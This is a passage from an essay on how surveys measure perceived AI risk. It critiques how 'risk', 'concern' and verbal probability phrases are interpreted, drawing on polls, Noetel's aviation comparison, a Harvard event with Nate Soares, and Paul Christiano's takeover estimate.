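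Both groups also rated surveillance as riskier than the destruction of humanity. If "risk" meant severity, extinction would rank higher. It would also rank higher for the public if "risk" meant expected loss, because they rated its likelihood only a little below the middle of the scale, and even a 1% chance of everyone dying is a far greater expected loss than near-certain surveillance. Some people may have been judging how little explanation an event would need, as on the normic account, and surveillance would need hardly any. The averages may also combine opposite answers. A rating of 42 could come from some people choosing the top of the scale because nothing could be worse than extinction, and others choosing the bottom because they didn't expect it.

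### What the weak correlations can't show

The correlations of 0.21 and 0.14 measure whether people who gave high likelihoods on average also gave high risk ratings on average. They don't show that either group ignores likelihood when judging risk. To learn whether likelier events seem riskier, we need to compare the 71 scenarios. The correlations across scenarios are even lower, at 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts, but the scenarios include benefits as well as threats, and a higher chance that AI will improve our health is no reason to call that outcome riskier.

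The result changes for scenarios people dislike. The public gave 16 of the 71 scenarios an average rating of −40 or lower for how positive the development would be. Across those 16, the published averages give a correlation between likelihood and risk of about 0.35 for the public and 0.82 for the experts. The experts' correlation is also about 0.82 across the scenarios they rated −40 or lower themselves. So experts' risk ratings followed likelihood closely for clearly bad scenarios. The public's may have followed it weakly, but with only 16 scenarios, a correlation of 0.35 could be chance.

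But the experts put extinction far below criminal misuse, so they may not have been calculating expected losses. About 25 of them rated each scenario, so their averages are rough. The experts were also a convenience sample. Of the 119, 77 lived in Germany and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

The difference between the public and experts also depends on how the correlation is calculated. Across people, risk and benefit were much more closely related among the public than among experts, but across scenarios the two groups' correlations were almost identical, at −0.52 and −0.53. Some of the relationship across people comes from the random selection of statements, because anyone who drew unpleasant ones would report more risk and less benefit.

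The biggest problem is that nobody told the participants what "risk" meant. When asked about the risk of self-driving cars, one person might give the chance that the cars will hurt them, while another might assume that the cars exist and rate how bad the harm could be. The question about whether a development was positive included an instruction to suppose that it came true, but the question about risk didn't. The two groups also rated different words, because the public answered in German and the experts in English.

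### Concern is not a probability either

Many polls ask how people feel about AI without using the word "risk". *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put similar questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The two groups differed most on subjects such as medical care and jobs. Both were pessimistic about subjects that depend on trust, such as elections.

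Whether the public or experts seem more worried about AI depends on the topic and on whom the researchers count as an expert. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked the public and a group of technology experts where AI would do more harm than good. On privacy, 79% of the experts and 66% of the public expected more harm than good. The figures were 70% and 37% on inequality of wealth, and 67% and 51% on elections. The public was more pessimistic about jobs, where 55% expected more harm than good, compared with 43% of the experts.

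The answer also depends on whose risk people are considering. In another Pew survey, of 11,004 adults, 62% expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves, according to Communications of the ACM. Someone in the first group but not the second could consistently call AI a high risk to workers and a low risk to themselves. Brauner and colleagues asked about personal risk, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what people fear for others, although the answers about society were similar in that survey.

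None of Pew's questions measures a probability. A nurse who thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job to AI and a parent who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill his children may both say they are "more concerned than excited".

### As safe as flying

In a survey of 933 Australians reported by the psychologist Michael Noetel, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year, or one for every 30 million passenger boardings. It reports that expert forecasters put AI risk at least 4,000 times higher, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

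Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, and nobody has counted that many deaths from AI. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which match the estimates of the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Those estimates give multiples close to Noetel's if we assume that extinction kills 8 billion people and any smaller catastrophe kills 800 million, the fewest deaths that the tournament counted as a catastrophe.

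| Tournament group and period | Average deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 to 2100 | 570,000 | 3,800 |
| AI experts, 2022 to 2100 | 4 million | 27,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 to 2030 | 11,000 | 70 |
| AI experts, 2022 to 2030 | 530,000 | 3,500 |

The arithmetic behind "4,000 times" is sound, but Noetel is wrong to call it the level of risk that Australians "currently face". The superforecasters expected most of the danger to come later in the century, and their estimates up to 2030 give a multiple of about 70. The comparison to five crashes a day is also misleading, because it presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady loss. The superforecasters thought the most likely number of deaths from an AI catastrophe this century was zero.

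The multiple also depends on the unit. Noetel quotes aviation's risk per flight, and nobody has agreed what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. Suppose a billion people each use AI once a day. At 600,000 deaths a year, there would be one death for about every 600,000 uses, which is about 50 times the risk of a flight. But the number of deaths per year would be 4,000 times the number from airliners. The airline figure is a frequency probability based on billions of journeys, while the AI figure is a subjective probability. Stated correctly, the claim would be that, if the superforecasters are right, AI will kill thousands of times as many people a year, on average over this century, as airliners do now.

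We also don't know what the 94% had in mind. Few people could say how often passengers die in air crashes, so they may have meant that someone independent should test AI systems before release and investigate accidents, as happens with aircraft. Other answers in the survey fit that reading. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

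Some of the survey's questions did give probabilities. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority still supported a 50-year delay. About half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

If only a person's own lifespan counts, refusing that last offer looks like a mistake. By accepting, someone who expects to live another 40 years would lose 0.4 years on average (1% of 40) and gain nearly 20. A person can still refuse consistently by giving enough weight to the deaths of people who never agreed to the bargain, and perhaps the loss of humanity's future. Others may have refused because they didn't believe the promise, or because any chance of catastrophe sounded unacceptable, even 0.001%. Varying the percentage in the survey could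 separate these people, since those who respond to probability should accept the offer once the risk is low enough.

### An evening at Harvard

Even when a survey asks for a probability, the answer may not be stable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments before the audience joined in.

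Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and afterwards. Their median probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Participants had picked from seven ranges, and the analysis used the middle of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

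People who had known little about the subject changed most, and 60% of them moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Good arguments could produce this pattern, because newcomers would not have heard them before. A persuasive speaker could also produce it, as could a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk from a sceptic, and Soares and Kestin, who wrote it, also ran the event. It shows that an hour can change what some people say about the probability of extinction, at least on the same evening, but not whether their new answers are more accurate.

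Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or more. So at least a third of them considered it a priority while putting the probability below 40%. As in Field's survey of AI researchers, people could be concerned without thinking the probability was high.

The survey also attached a phrase to each range, probably to help people who aren't used to percentages. "Under 5%" was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and "20–40%" was labelled "possible but unlikely". Someone who thinks the chance is 4% and someone who thinks it is one in a million would both have to tick the lowest box, although their estimates differ by a factor of 40,000. People also disagree about what such phrases mean, so someone who believed 4% but considered that far from impossible might have been tempted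 to tick the next box up.

### How high is a high risk?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

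Later experiments found the same problem with readers. European regulators call a medicine's side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients. In a British study from 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues told some patients taking statins that constipation was a common side effect, and these patients estimated their own chance of getting it at 34% on average. Others were told that it affected 2.5% of patients, and they overestimated by much less, at 8% on average.

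The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes a key to its terms that defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading sentences from its reports often gave the phrase a much lower probability, even when they could consult the key. Readers' estimates were closer to the key when the sentence included the numbers next to the words.

"High risk" is even less clear than "very likely", because it can refer to the probability, the severity or both. What counts as high also varies with the subject. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency describes an area as high-risk if it has at least a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, but few people would call a 1% chance of losing a raffle ticket a high risk.

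AI experts use "high risk" as loosely as everyone else. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported. Some listeners will have understood that a takeover was more likely than not. The phrase would fit a chance of about 3% over three years by the standard of the flood maps. Others may have heard only that a takeover would be terrible.

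If the 10% that Christiano gave for the following year applied to each of the three years, the total would be about 27%. That is alarming, but Christiano could consider the risk high and still expect no takeover by the end of 2029. A listener who heard "more likely than not" would misunderstand the estimate, as would a journalist who later wrote that the prediction had failed because no takeover had occurred.

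As with expert surveys, the remedy is to name the event, the date, the probability and any assumptions about what people will do. People who dislike percentages can use a comparison. A 3% chance is about the chance of throwing two sixes with a pair of dice, and 27% is slightly more than the chance of tossing two heads in a row. Pollsters can ask separately how likely an event is, how bad it would be, and whether it would be acceptable for a company to impose that chance on other people. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate, and assumes that AI companies carry on much as they do now, could replace "there is a high risk of an AI takeover" with "I think there is about a one in ten chance that, by the end of next year, AI systems will have taken control from people and we won't be able to take it back. It probably won't happen, but it would be so bad that we should act now."
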